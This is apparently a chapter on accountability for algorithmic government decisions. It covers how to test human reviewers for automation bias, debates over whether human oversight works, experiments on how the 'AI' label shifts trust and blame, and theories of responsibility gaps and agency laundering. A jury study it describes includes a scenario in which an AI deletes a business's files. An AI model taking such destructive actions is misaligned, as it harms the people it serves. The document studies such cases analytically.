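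Penalties for overriding can be informal. Suppose a reviewer has to finish 60 cases in an eight-hour day, which allows eight minutes each. Approving a recommendation takes one click, but overriding it means writing a justification that takes 24 minutes, the time allotted for three cases. A manager who ranks staff by output will raise this with her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm reviewers' careers where managers measure speed. An auditor can check this by asking for performance targets and comparing the appraisals of staff who override often with those of staff who rarely do.

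Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort, and also when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. Requiring a written justification, as California does when a parole agent overrides the discharge form, is sometimes worthwhile because it discourages arbitrary decisions. Requiring an equally long justification when the agent agrees with the form would keep that benefit without making agreement the easier choice.

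### Planting errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers some recommendations that the auditor knows are wrong. A careful reviewer must be able to find each planted error from the file, as the students could with their gauges. The auditor also needs correct recommendations for comparison, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Suppose she adds 100 test cases to a reviewer's ordinary work over several weeks, half with wrong recommendations and half with right ones. She could sort the results into the four categories that Kahn and colleagues use. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good.

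| | Recommendation is wrong | Recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows it | Automation bias: 20 | Correct use: 45 |
| Reviewer rejects it | Correct rejection: 30 | Algorithm aversion: 5 |

This reviewer caught 60% of the errors and rejected only 10% of the good recommendations. A colleague who rejected 60% of each would have caught as many errors without telling good recommendations from bad ones. With only 50 planted errors, the first reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so conclusions about a whole office are safer than conclusions about one person.

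The auditor can test for omissions by removing the system's warning from files with a known problem and checking whether reviewers notice the problem. She should use copies of closed cases and make sure no result takes effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of the test. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. The test is worth repeating after some months, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research showing that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

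### Whether human oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, expects most such tests to go badly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require that a person have discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

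Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to judge when the algorithm is wrong. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges do override risk tools, but often to detain people the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Walter cites a later study which found that following the recommendations would have considerably reduced imprisonment without making the public less safe.

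His second argument is that a promise of human oversight persuades people to accept systems they would otherwise reject. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it raises the concerns about accuracy and due process that discretion was supposed to settle.

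Human oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" by the people who were supposed to check the AI. The investigators may well have been careless, but the chief's department had chosen to use software that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

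The best-known reply comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green accepts that staff overrode many of the errors.

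This is valuable evidence because trained staff were making real decisions, while many of the experiments Green cites used members of the public. Review may have helped because the staff had heard the caller's report and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. They may be much worse at catching a mistake that the model makes consistently, because then the wrong score looks normal. *Man and machine* reports similarly mixed results for judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

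Green's first argument has strong evidence if it means that agencies can't assume human review works, but Allegheny County shows that review sometimes works. His second argument has less direct support. The Wisconsin ruling and similar official statements show that people cite human oversight when they defend a system, but not how many of those systems would have been dropped if nobody could have promised oversight.

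Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly and get approval after a public review before using it. The justification should include evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. De-Arteaga's findings are evidence of this kind. An agency that has never tested its reviewers has no good basis for telling a court that they catch the system's mistakes.

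Even an excellent reviewer can't correct a wrong rule if her only job is to check that the system applied it properly. An Australian official could have checked every Robodebt calculation by hand, found the averages correct and approved each unlawful debt.

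## Measuring how the word AI changes trust and blame

A system's name, like a promise of human oversight, may persuade people to accept the system. A vendor who calls a points formula AI presumably expects it to sell better, and critics suspect that officials who say "the AI did it" get less blame. Comparing real cases can't settle either claim, because Robodebt and the ICE résumé screener differ in far more than what people called them. An experiment can settle both by keeping the system the same and changing only its name.

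Suppose a thousand people read that the town refused a family an insulation grant. Half of them, chosen at random, read that a points formula produced the refusal, and the other half read that an AI system did. The family, the score and the letter are the same in both versions. If the two groups answer questions about trust and blame differently, by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

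Researchers should separately measure how far the people who use a system follow its output (trust), what auditors, judges or legislators ask about the system (scrutiny), and whom the public holds responsible when it goes wrong (blame). A housing officer might follow a score more readily when it is called "AI", while an auditor might ask harder questions about it, so we can infer little about one outcome from evidence about another.

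### Ten names for one system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, showed each of 397 people one of ten terms, with no description of a system. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than an "algorithm" and more like a human than most of the other terms. "Computer program" also scored high for capability, but it was more familiar and sounded easier to control. The term explained 18% of the variation in rated capability and 11% in rated complexity.

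The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 on a five-point scale. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who have to compare a machine with a human may stop caring which kind of machine it is.

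In a second experiment, 622 people read a story in which either a manager or a system given one of six names assigned an employee a maintenance job or evaluated his calls with customers. People rated an "algorithm" and a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than an "artificial intelligence". They also trusted an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" and a "robot" more than an "artificial intelligence". "Computer program" did not differ reliably from "artificial intelligence" on either measure. The system's name made no difference on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

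So the AI label somewhat reduced trust in the system. The effect also depended on the job. The "statistical model" got the best ratings of the six when it evaluated Chris's performance and the worst when it assigned his work. Participants never saw the system produce anything, so the ratings reflect only their first impressions of the words.

Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, came closer to the practice that critics complain about, in which companies relabel simple statistical models as AI. They measured whether people followed the advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance she could have moved:

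weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

Someone who starts at 40, receives advice of 50 and settles on 42 has moved 2 out of a possible 10, which gives the advice a weight of 0.2.

*Imperfections of Machine Learning* (Leffrang, 2025) reports two experiments with 120 participants. Participants gave more weight to human advisers whose titles suggested more expertise, even though the advice was the same. The labels on algorithms made no significant difference to how much advice participants took, although they reported seeing the differently named algorithms differently. An auditor should therefore not treat a survey about attitudes to AI as evidence of what staff do with its recommendations. A sample of 120 could still miss a small effect of the algorithm labels.

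The label "learning" did change behavior. *Preventing algorithm aversion* describes five studies with 1,167 participants, who used an algorithm more in financial and health tasks when it carried that label. "Learning" implies that the advice will improve, while "AI" implies nothing in particular. If that difference matters, investigators should look more closely at the specific claims in a vendor's brochure than at its use of the term "AI".

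### Help from an AI that did not exist

Some researchers have borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine, where patients may feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. They give people a task and falsely tell them that an AI is helping.

For *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Thomas Kosch and colleagues analyzed the results of 255 people who solved the same 20 word puzzles online. Nothing adjusted the difficulty, but the researchers told only one group this. They told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that a neural network would read their stress through the webcam and adapt the puzzles to it.

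People who believed in the adjustment for mistakes rated their expected performance higher than the first group did, and they also rated their performance higher afterwards. Both effects were fairly small (r = 0.24 before the puzzles and 0.17 after, where 1 is the maximum). Believing in the neural network had no significant effect on either rating. Neither description changed how many puzzles people got wrong. The researchers count both imaginary systems as AI, although the adjustment for mistakes is a simple rule that anyone could state in a sentence.

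Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether a negative description of an AI would have the opposite effect. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed for a twentieth of a second. The researchers attached electrodes to the participants' fingers and said an AI would adapt the pace to their stress during half the trials. About half the participants read that the AI had improved people's performance, and the rest read that it had made performance worse and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI on.

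Participants did very slightly better with the imaginary AI on, averaging 604 milliseconds per letter instead of 611 and getting 90.1% of letters right instead of 89.4%. Practice made far more difference to their speed, cutting the average time by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the session.

It isn't clear that belief in AI caused even this small gain. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the gain was no larger for them than for the doubters. Perhaps the on-screen message that the system was active made everyone concentrate. Some people may also have begun to doubt the system only when the researchers asked.

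Kloft and colleagues then gave the bad description to 90 other people online. Some had to show they understood it by answering questions correctly before they could continue. This lowered their average rating of how well they expected to perform with the AI to 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 among those who could skip past the description.

In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets three times with an ordinary office mouse. The students used it once as a plain mouse, once with "predictive AI" that supposedly smoothed their movements, and once with a fake sensor that supposedly read their pulse and sweat. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for each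 imaginary AI. The effect is large, but the question asked students to compare the settings, which invited them to rate the AI settings higher.

Their clicking did not improve. A standard score that combines speed and accuracy was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, and 5.57 and 5.60 with the imaginary AIs. Error rates, workload and ease of use did not differ significantly either. In interviews, some students still described improvements, and one liked the predictive AI because "I didn't have to make such large hand movements". None of the students suspected a trick, even when the researchers asked.

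Von Felten and colleagues recruited enough students to detect a medium-sized effect, but probably not one as small as the seven milliseconds in the letter task, so the two results are compatible. Both results should make an agency wary of pilot projects in which staff say that a new AI tool makes them faster. The agency should time staff with and without the tool, and keep the tool's name off the screen in both conditions.

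### Delegating to a machine

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's passengers noticed a sharp rise in fares. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which had supposedly reacted to higher demand. The public stayed angry, and Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether he was right.

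The study's 149 participants each solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose to let either her own answers or a substitute's decide whether another participant got a bonus. For 76 people the substitute was another participant, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so nobody had reason to think it better or worse.

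Participants then judged whoever had made this choice for them. They could raise or cut that person's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which one applied. These are the average amounts.

| | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human substitute, good outcome | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Human substitute, bad outcome | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
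| Machine substitute, good outcome | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Machine substitute, bad outcome | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant (p = 0.041; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Feier and colleagues conclude that when a task failed, people who had delegated it to a machine escaped some of the blame, while people who had delegated it to a human did not. After a good outcome, neither group lost credit by delegating.

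The evidence for a special leniency toward machines is weaker than this suggests. The claim depends on whether 4.43 differs reliably from 0.97, which the paper doesn't test. A rough calculation from its averages and p-values suggests that chance would produce a difference of this size about one time in five. People in the machine group were also more generous to delegators after good outcomes, by almost as much. They may simply have liked the decision to use a machine, regardless of the outcome.

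The result for human substitutes is also unusual, because earlier experiments the paper cites found that people can shift blame by delegating to another person, even one with no power to change the outcome. If delegating to a person often shifts blame too, a machine may offer no special protection from blame.

Participants did not seem to use the machine to avoid blame. Of those offered the machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those offered a person, which was not a significant difference. People delegated more when they thought they had solved the puzzles badly, which was sensible and considerate because someone else's bonus was at stake. The paper also cites an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people made a joint decision with either a machine or another person about how to divide money. Those paired with a machine behaved slightly but not significantly less selfishly,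 and felt about as responsible and guilty as those paired with a person.

### Blame for bail decisions and discrimination

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments on bail decisions, which used real cases from Broward County, Florida, and recommendations derived from COMPAS scores. In each experiment, 200 people read about such decisions and judged the responsible party, which was sometimes an AI and sometimes a human. That party was an adviser in one experiment and the decision-maker in the other.

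People blamed the AI about as much as the human and held both similarly liable for compensation. They did so even though they were much more inclined to say that the human had the task, the authority and the duty to protect a defendant's rights.

They also expected both the AI and the human to justify the decision. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring scrutiny, and it gives officials no reason to think the public will excuse them from explaining an "AI" decision. It doesn't show what professional overseers do. The members of Congress who wrote to ICE about training, for example, didn't ask about its "AI tool".

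Explanations could affect who gets the blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argued that people may see a system that gives reasons as something they can blame, which would draw attention away from its developers. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested explanations as part of three studies with 1,153 people and found that a simple explanation did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users.

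When the system gave a person's race or gender as a reason for its decision, people blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. Across the three studies, unfairness mostly raised blame for the developers, and harm mostly raised blame for the users. Participants blamed the AI as much as the people involved if they thought a machine could be blamed at all, and otherwise did not blame it.

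Participants still put a lot of blame on developers and users, so they could condemn the machine without excusing anyone. The results count against the simplest version of the scapegoat theory, in which blaming the AI more always means blaming people less. They also suggest that evidence of unfairness, such as the nationality input in the Dutch childcare model, can direct public anger at the people who built a system, whatever it is called.

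Other researchers have found that people react differently to machines and humans, but not always in the same direction. Feier and colleagues cite work by Bigman and others in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than the same discrimination by a person. In one study of car accidents, people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made mistakes, while in another they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

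### Taking the AI off the list

A court can't order an AI to pay damages, so a juror who blames one has to assign that blame to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports how 199 Americans did this. Each acted as a juror in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI that deleted a business's files. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

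In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They blamed it most often for the manuscript and the deleted files, in nearly 40% of verdicts, and least often for the weight-loss plan, in about 10%.

Three jurors happened to start from the same verdict on the manuscript, and then moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
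| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved fault away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Suppose the victim lost $100,000 and the law reduces her compensation by her share of the fault. She would get $90,000 from the first of these jurors and $75,000 from the last, though both originally found her 10% at fault.

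How often blame moved to the victim or the user depends on who one thinks should have taken the AI's share. If the company should take all of it, as an employer would for an employee, then the victim or the user got too much in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone else's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 26 out of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds, because the higher one includes jurors who only rescaled their percentages. One juror in the weight-loss case gave the AI's share to the company, explaining that "its creator should bear the burden", but most jurors did not give the company the whole share.

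No group of jurors repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the 27% may reflect second thoughts that jurors would have had anyway. The study also doesn't compare an AI with a "computer program", which jurors might have blamed less in the first place. But it gives lawyers a reason to say early in a trial that the machine can't be at fault, and to explain why its share of the blame should go to a particular party.

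### The comparison that would settle it

Most of these blame studies compare a machine with a human. Their results can help predict how the public will react when software replaces a clerk, but the critics' claim is about a simple rule that someone calls AI. A test of that claim has to keep the rule the same in every condition. The studies by Langer and colleagues and by Leffrang and Mueller changed only the name of a system, but they measured impressions and advice-taking, not whom people blamed after a failure. None of the studies described here compared an agency or a politician who cites an AI with one who gives the same account without using the word "AI".

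Attitudes may also have changed since Langer and colleagues ran their survey, before ChatGPT existed. Their participants found "artificial intelligence" less familiar than "algorithm". By June 2026, almost half of American adults reported using AI chatbots, according to Nguyen and colleagues. People who have seen a chatbot invent a source may react differently to the term than people who knew it from films.

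The insulation grants could be used to test this directly. Every participant reads that the town refused a grant to a family with a toddler and that the child later went to hospital. A named housing director had approved the method behind the refusal. The researchers vary whether the director's statement calls the method "a clerk using a points table", "a points formula", "a computer program" or "an AI system", but it is always the same points table. They also vary whether the refusal was right or wrong under the town's regulations, and whether participants can see the table. Afterwards, they tell all participants which descriptions were false.

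Participants rate how much the director, the programmer, the mayor and the system are each to blame, from 0 to 100. The ratings are separate because if they had to add up to 100, any blame for the system would automatically reduce the director's share. Participants then divide the family's compensation among those who could pay, which shows who takes on the system's blame when money is owed.

To measure trust, researchers ask housing officers to estimate each household's risk before and after seeing its score, then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the estimates move toward the score. To measure scrutiny, they need auditors, journalists or legislative staff, who may request five documents from a list of 12. The list includes the points table, the director's approval, the change log and training data, although no training data exist. The researchers plant a mistake in the table,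 such as giving no points for a child under five when the regulations require one. They record who asks for the table, who finds the mistake, and who identifies the director as the person who approved it. If the AI label misdirects overseers, more of them will request training data and fewer will read the table.

Detecting a small difference between two names (a fifth of a standard deviation) takes about 400 people for each name. Testing whether the name matters more after a wrong refusal than after a right one takes about 800 people in each of four groups, because it requires comparing two differences. The delegation experiment did not make that comparison. Langer and colleagues paid £0.67 for a four-minute questionnaire, so at that rate 3,200 members of the public would cost roughly £2,100 before fees. Auditors would cost more and be harder to find.

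If the director gets less blame for using "an AI system" than for using "a points formula", the critics are right that the word reduces blame. If calling it "a computer program" reduces his blame just as much, the excuse is automation, and "AI" adds nothing. If the effect disappears when people can see the table, publishing the rule would be a better remedy than restricting the use of "AI". The researchers should also decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps five points out of 100. They could then distinguish a result that rules out any important effect from one that is inconclusive because they asked too few people.

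## Deciding who is answerable

An investigator has to give reasons for naming one official and not another, whereas jurors in an experiment can divide blame however they like. The investigator therefore needs conditions that a person either meets or doesn't. Philosophers and political theorists have proposed several sets of conditions, and they disagree mainly about whether somebody always meets them.

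### Many hands

Suppose the town in the insulation example wrongly refuses a grant and a child falls ill. A clerk wrote the points table, the council approved it, a contractor turned it into code, and a housing officer signed the letter. Each can blame the other three. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organization's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

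Thompson thinks investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it, and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examines the excuses officials usually offer.

One excuse is that somebody else would have done it anyway. If that excuses the clerk, it also excuses whoever would have replaced her, and everyone after that, so nobody is answerable. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same.

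Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. At Minab, a commander who didn't know that the building was a school could still be responsible if he should have known that old target entries were often wrong. CNN's sources say that senior officials had received warnings about this.

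An official who says "I had no choice" usually had options she disliked, and she is still responsible for choosing among them. A reviewer given eight minutes for a file can't be blamed for reading quickly, but perhaps she could have reported that eight minutes was too short.

Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. The question "Who decided that an unanswered questionnaire was proof of fraud?" probably has a good answer, unlike the broader "Who is responsible for the Michigan scandal?"

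The harm may still be far greater than the combined faults of everyone involved. Thompson proposes giving a named person or body the duty to watch how an organization makes decisions and to fix or report defects, so that the next investigator knows whom to ask. The overseer should be independent and know the organization well, but these requirements conflict because the people who know an organization best tend to have friends in it.

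He criticizes the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. One of its chairs later explained that if the report had faulted Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, newspapers would have written about nothing else. That fear is realistic, but a report that names nobody gives the next official in the post little reason to act differently. The inspector general who examined ICE's training cuts did name the office that had dictated them.

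### When nobody had control

When many people contribute to a decision, there are too many candidates for who is answerable, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there can also be no candidate at all. He holds that we can justly hold a person responsible only for what she controls, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through a manual that explains what the machine will do.

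A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. Because the elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory, neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted the delay. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, and thinks it is unrealistic to stop using such machines.

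Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the military that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commander to fully control him but understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

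*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. But both discuss machines that choose and attack targets without asking anyone, and nobody has described Lavender or Maven that way. Sparrow writes that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for the time being. He adds that a fighter pilot may depend completely on a computer to tell friend from foe, and then it is unclear whether the pilot answers for the computer's mistake. An essay from the Prindle Institute applies a similar idea to Minab, arguing that gaps in responsibility vary in size and that software which proposes targets creates a small one even though people approve them.

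### What people still chose

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap. Wood (2024) argues that one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying autonomous weapons and for what follows. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* argues more cautiously that such systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

One of Matthias's own examples supports the doubters. He describes a program that checks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers set it to report cancer in uncertain cases, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Matthias concludes that they can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. But they chose the threshold, and a healthy patient who spent a month expecting to die could reasonably ask them why. They would have a good answer, which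 shows that a person can be answerable for a decision without being guilty of anything.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as knowing. In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict how often its elevators will fail. He dismisses it too quickly, on the grounds that a statistic doesn't rule out an error in a particular case. An officer who lowers a targeting tool's threshold, as in the invented Lavender figures, can know that most of the added men are civilians without knowing which ones. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, where shells sometimes land in the wrong place and the officer who orders the fire accepts that risk.

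This answer assumes that somebody measured the error rate or had a duty to. If those with the duty didn't measure it, their ignorance was negligent and does not excuse them. The remaining case is a fitted model that passes every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody could have expected. Matthias may well be right that nobody is answerable for that failure, but somebody is still answerable for the decision to rely on the model.

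A readable rule leaves almost nothing in that category. Matthias, the philosopher who named the responsibility gap, writes that errors in a conventional program always belong to the programmer, who can find and fix them. He sees no great difficulty with older AI that reasons from written rules either, because anyone can inspect and correct the rules. By his reasoning, there is no responsibility gap in Robodebt's averaging, DUO's points or a search for the word "officer". His account needs correcting only where it assigns every error to the programmer. A programmer who accurately codes a bad specification has done her job, and the questions should go to whoever wrote or approved the specification.

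*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes a more troubling argument, because it also applies to simple rules. It argues that responsibility can fail to arise when decisions come faster than people can understand them, and people accept a sign that something was checked instead of understanding the decision themselves. According to the paper, this problem does not depend on any particular technology and persists under any form of governance.

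Suppose an agency's points formula produces 600 refusals a day, and the two officers who approve them can each read only 30 files a day. The other 540 refusals take effect with an officer's signature, but nobody has understood them. It would be unfair to blame the officers for files they had no time to open, and the formula can't be held responsible, so in this sense nobody took responsibility for those 540 decisions.

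But somebody decided to issue 600 refusals a day with two officers. She could also work out how little time that left for each case, and she could have hired more staff, sent fewer cases or dropped the claim that a person reviews each one. In a government office, the number of decisions usually comes from a target in a plan, but the vacuum argument treats it as if it were set from outside. The argument explains well why a signature proves so little. It would also explain missing responsibility well in an organization where nobody had authority over both the number of cases and the number of staff, but the investigator should then ask who set it up that way.

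### The nearest operator

Investigators who reject the gap can still blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where the person closest to a machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A blocked pipe led to a shutdown, a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times had blamed it mainly on human error.

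The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she complains that reporters and officials looked mostly at them and much less at the people who had designed the room and run the plant.

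Detroit's police chief put his staff in the same position when he blamed "sloppy" investigators after a false facial recognition match. An article on AIhub adds that such workers not only take the blame but also correct the system's mistakes every day, and their managers then credit the system with being reliable. The call screeners in Allegheny County who overrode miscalculated scores did this kind of work, and it would be perverse to count the resulting decisions only as a success for the tool.

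The idea has to be applied carefully, because an operator can also be careless. A fair judgment depends on what she could see and do at the time. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name under orders to hurry had less control than whoever gave the order. An officer who had an hour but spent only 20 seconds would have much less excuse.

### Agency laundering, condition by condition

All of these accounts allow for honest confusion. Agency laundering describes something worse, and Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, define it with five conditions:

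1. Someone is morally responsible for a matter.
2. She ensures that another person, a process or a machine helps to cause what happens in it.
3. She credits that process, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, she obscures how far she caused the result herself.
5. She therefore fails to account properly for something she is responsible for.

Their first example, which involves no computer, is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it alone, but she appoints a committee of people she knows will vote for abolition, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. It would not be laundering if she had appointed the same committee because she believes in democratic government, and had merely expected the same vote. She would then owe her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up a committee.

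The two versions look identical from outside, so an investigator needs evidence of the head's reasons. Yet Rubel and colleagues also say that a company can launder its agency when it was merely negligent. Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, even describes people who do it innocently, when they are trying to explain a complicated system simply and say that an algorithm "decides". The safest course is to report the effect separately from the motive. An investigator who finds that the letter named no official and gave no rule still needs separate proof to find that the agency wanted to hide.

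Robodebt easily meets the early conditions. The Department of Human Services was responsible for making sure it claimed only debts that people owed. It had a program calculate debts by averaging income. The department's letters presented the tax office's figures as a discrepancy for the recipient to explain, which implied that the comparison was sound.

Whether the fourth condition is met depends on whom the department was addressing. A recipient who read the letter could not tell that officials had chosen to use the average, or that lawyers had doubted it. She got a demand for old payslips when she should have got an explanation, so one can reasonably argue that the department laundered its agency in its dealings with recipients. The evidence that it concealed information from Cabinet and the Ombudsman is much stronger, but that concealment did not depend on attributing the decision to a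 computer. No published evidence shows that officials automated the scheme to avoid questions, and the savings they expected explain the decision well enough.

The Lavender case fails at an earlier condition. Israel's army is responsible for choosing its targets. If the anonymous officers are right, it used Lavender's scores to put names on a list and treated the list as reliable after checking a sample. But the army says that analysts and commanders chose the targets. If the officers' account is true, the army has obscured how much the software contributed, which is the opposite of what the fourth condition requires. Its silence toward Human Rights Watch may be a serious failure to account for its conduct, but that silence doesn't attribute the decisions to a machine.

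To show laundering, an investigator would need something like a briefing that told staff to attribute targets to the software, or a memo that recommended it as a way to spread responsibility.

Rubel and colleagues find laundering in Houston, where the school district used a commercial program to score teachers and removed 20% to 25% of those rated ineffective in each of three years. The district would not correct an individual teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis was expensive and might change everyone else's. It defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that is different from how much a teacher contributed to the progress, so teachers got a faulty explanation of why they had lost their jobs.

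Rubel and colleagues clear the Wisconsin courts in the Loomis case because the state's supreme court required judges to have reasons for a sentence besides the COMPAS score. Green considers the same ruling a contradiction. Both can be right, since a judge may answer for a sentence and still be influenced by a score that he says made no difference. Rubel and colleagues allow for this, noting that if the judge found his reasons after reading the score, he hid the software's part in the decision, not his own.

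They also apply their theory to Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap. A toy company whose learning robot knocks over a toddler could say that nobody can predict a learning machine, and so avoid questions about why it sold the robot without testing it near children. An official who claims a responsibility gap may be using the claim to launder her agency, or she may be telling the truth. Her test records should help to show which.

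### Automated decisions in European law

Legislators can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance who has to answer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the duty on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed. A person who wants an explanation does not first have to prove that the controller was at fault.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR does not mention artificial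 intelligence, so if the clerk's points table issued refusals by itself, they would be automated decisions just as much as the refusals issued by the analyst's model.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organization to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who signs them. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights, which it considered a trade secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

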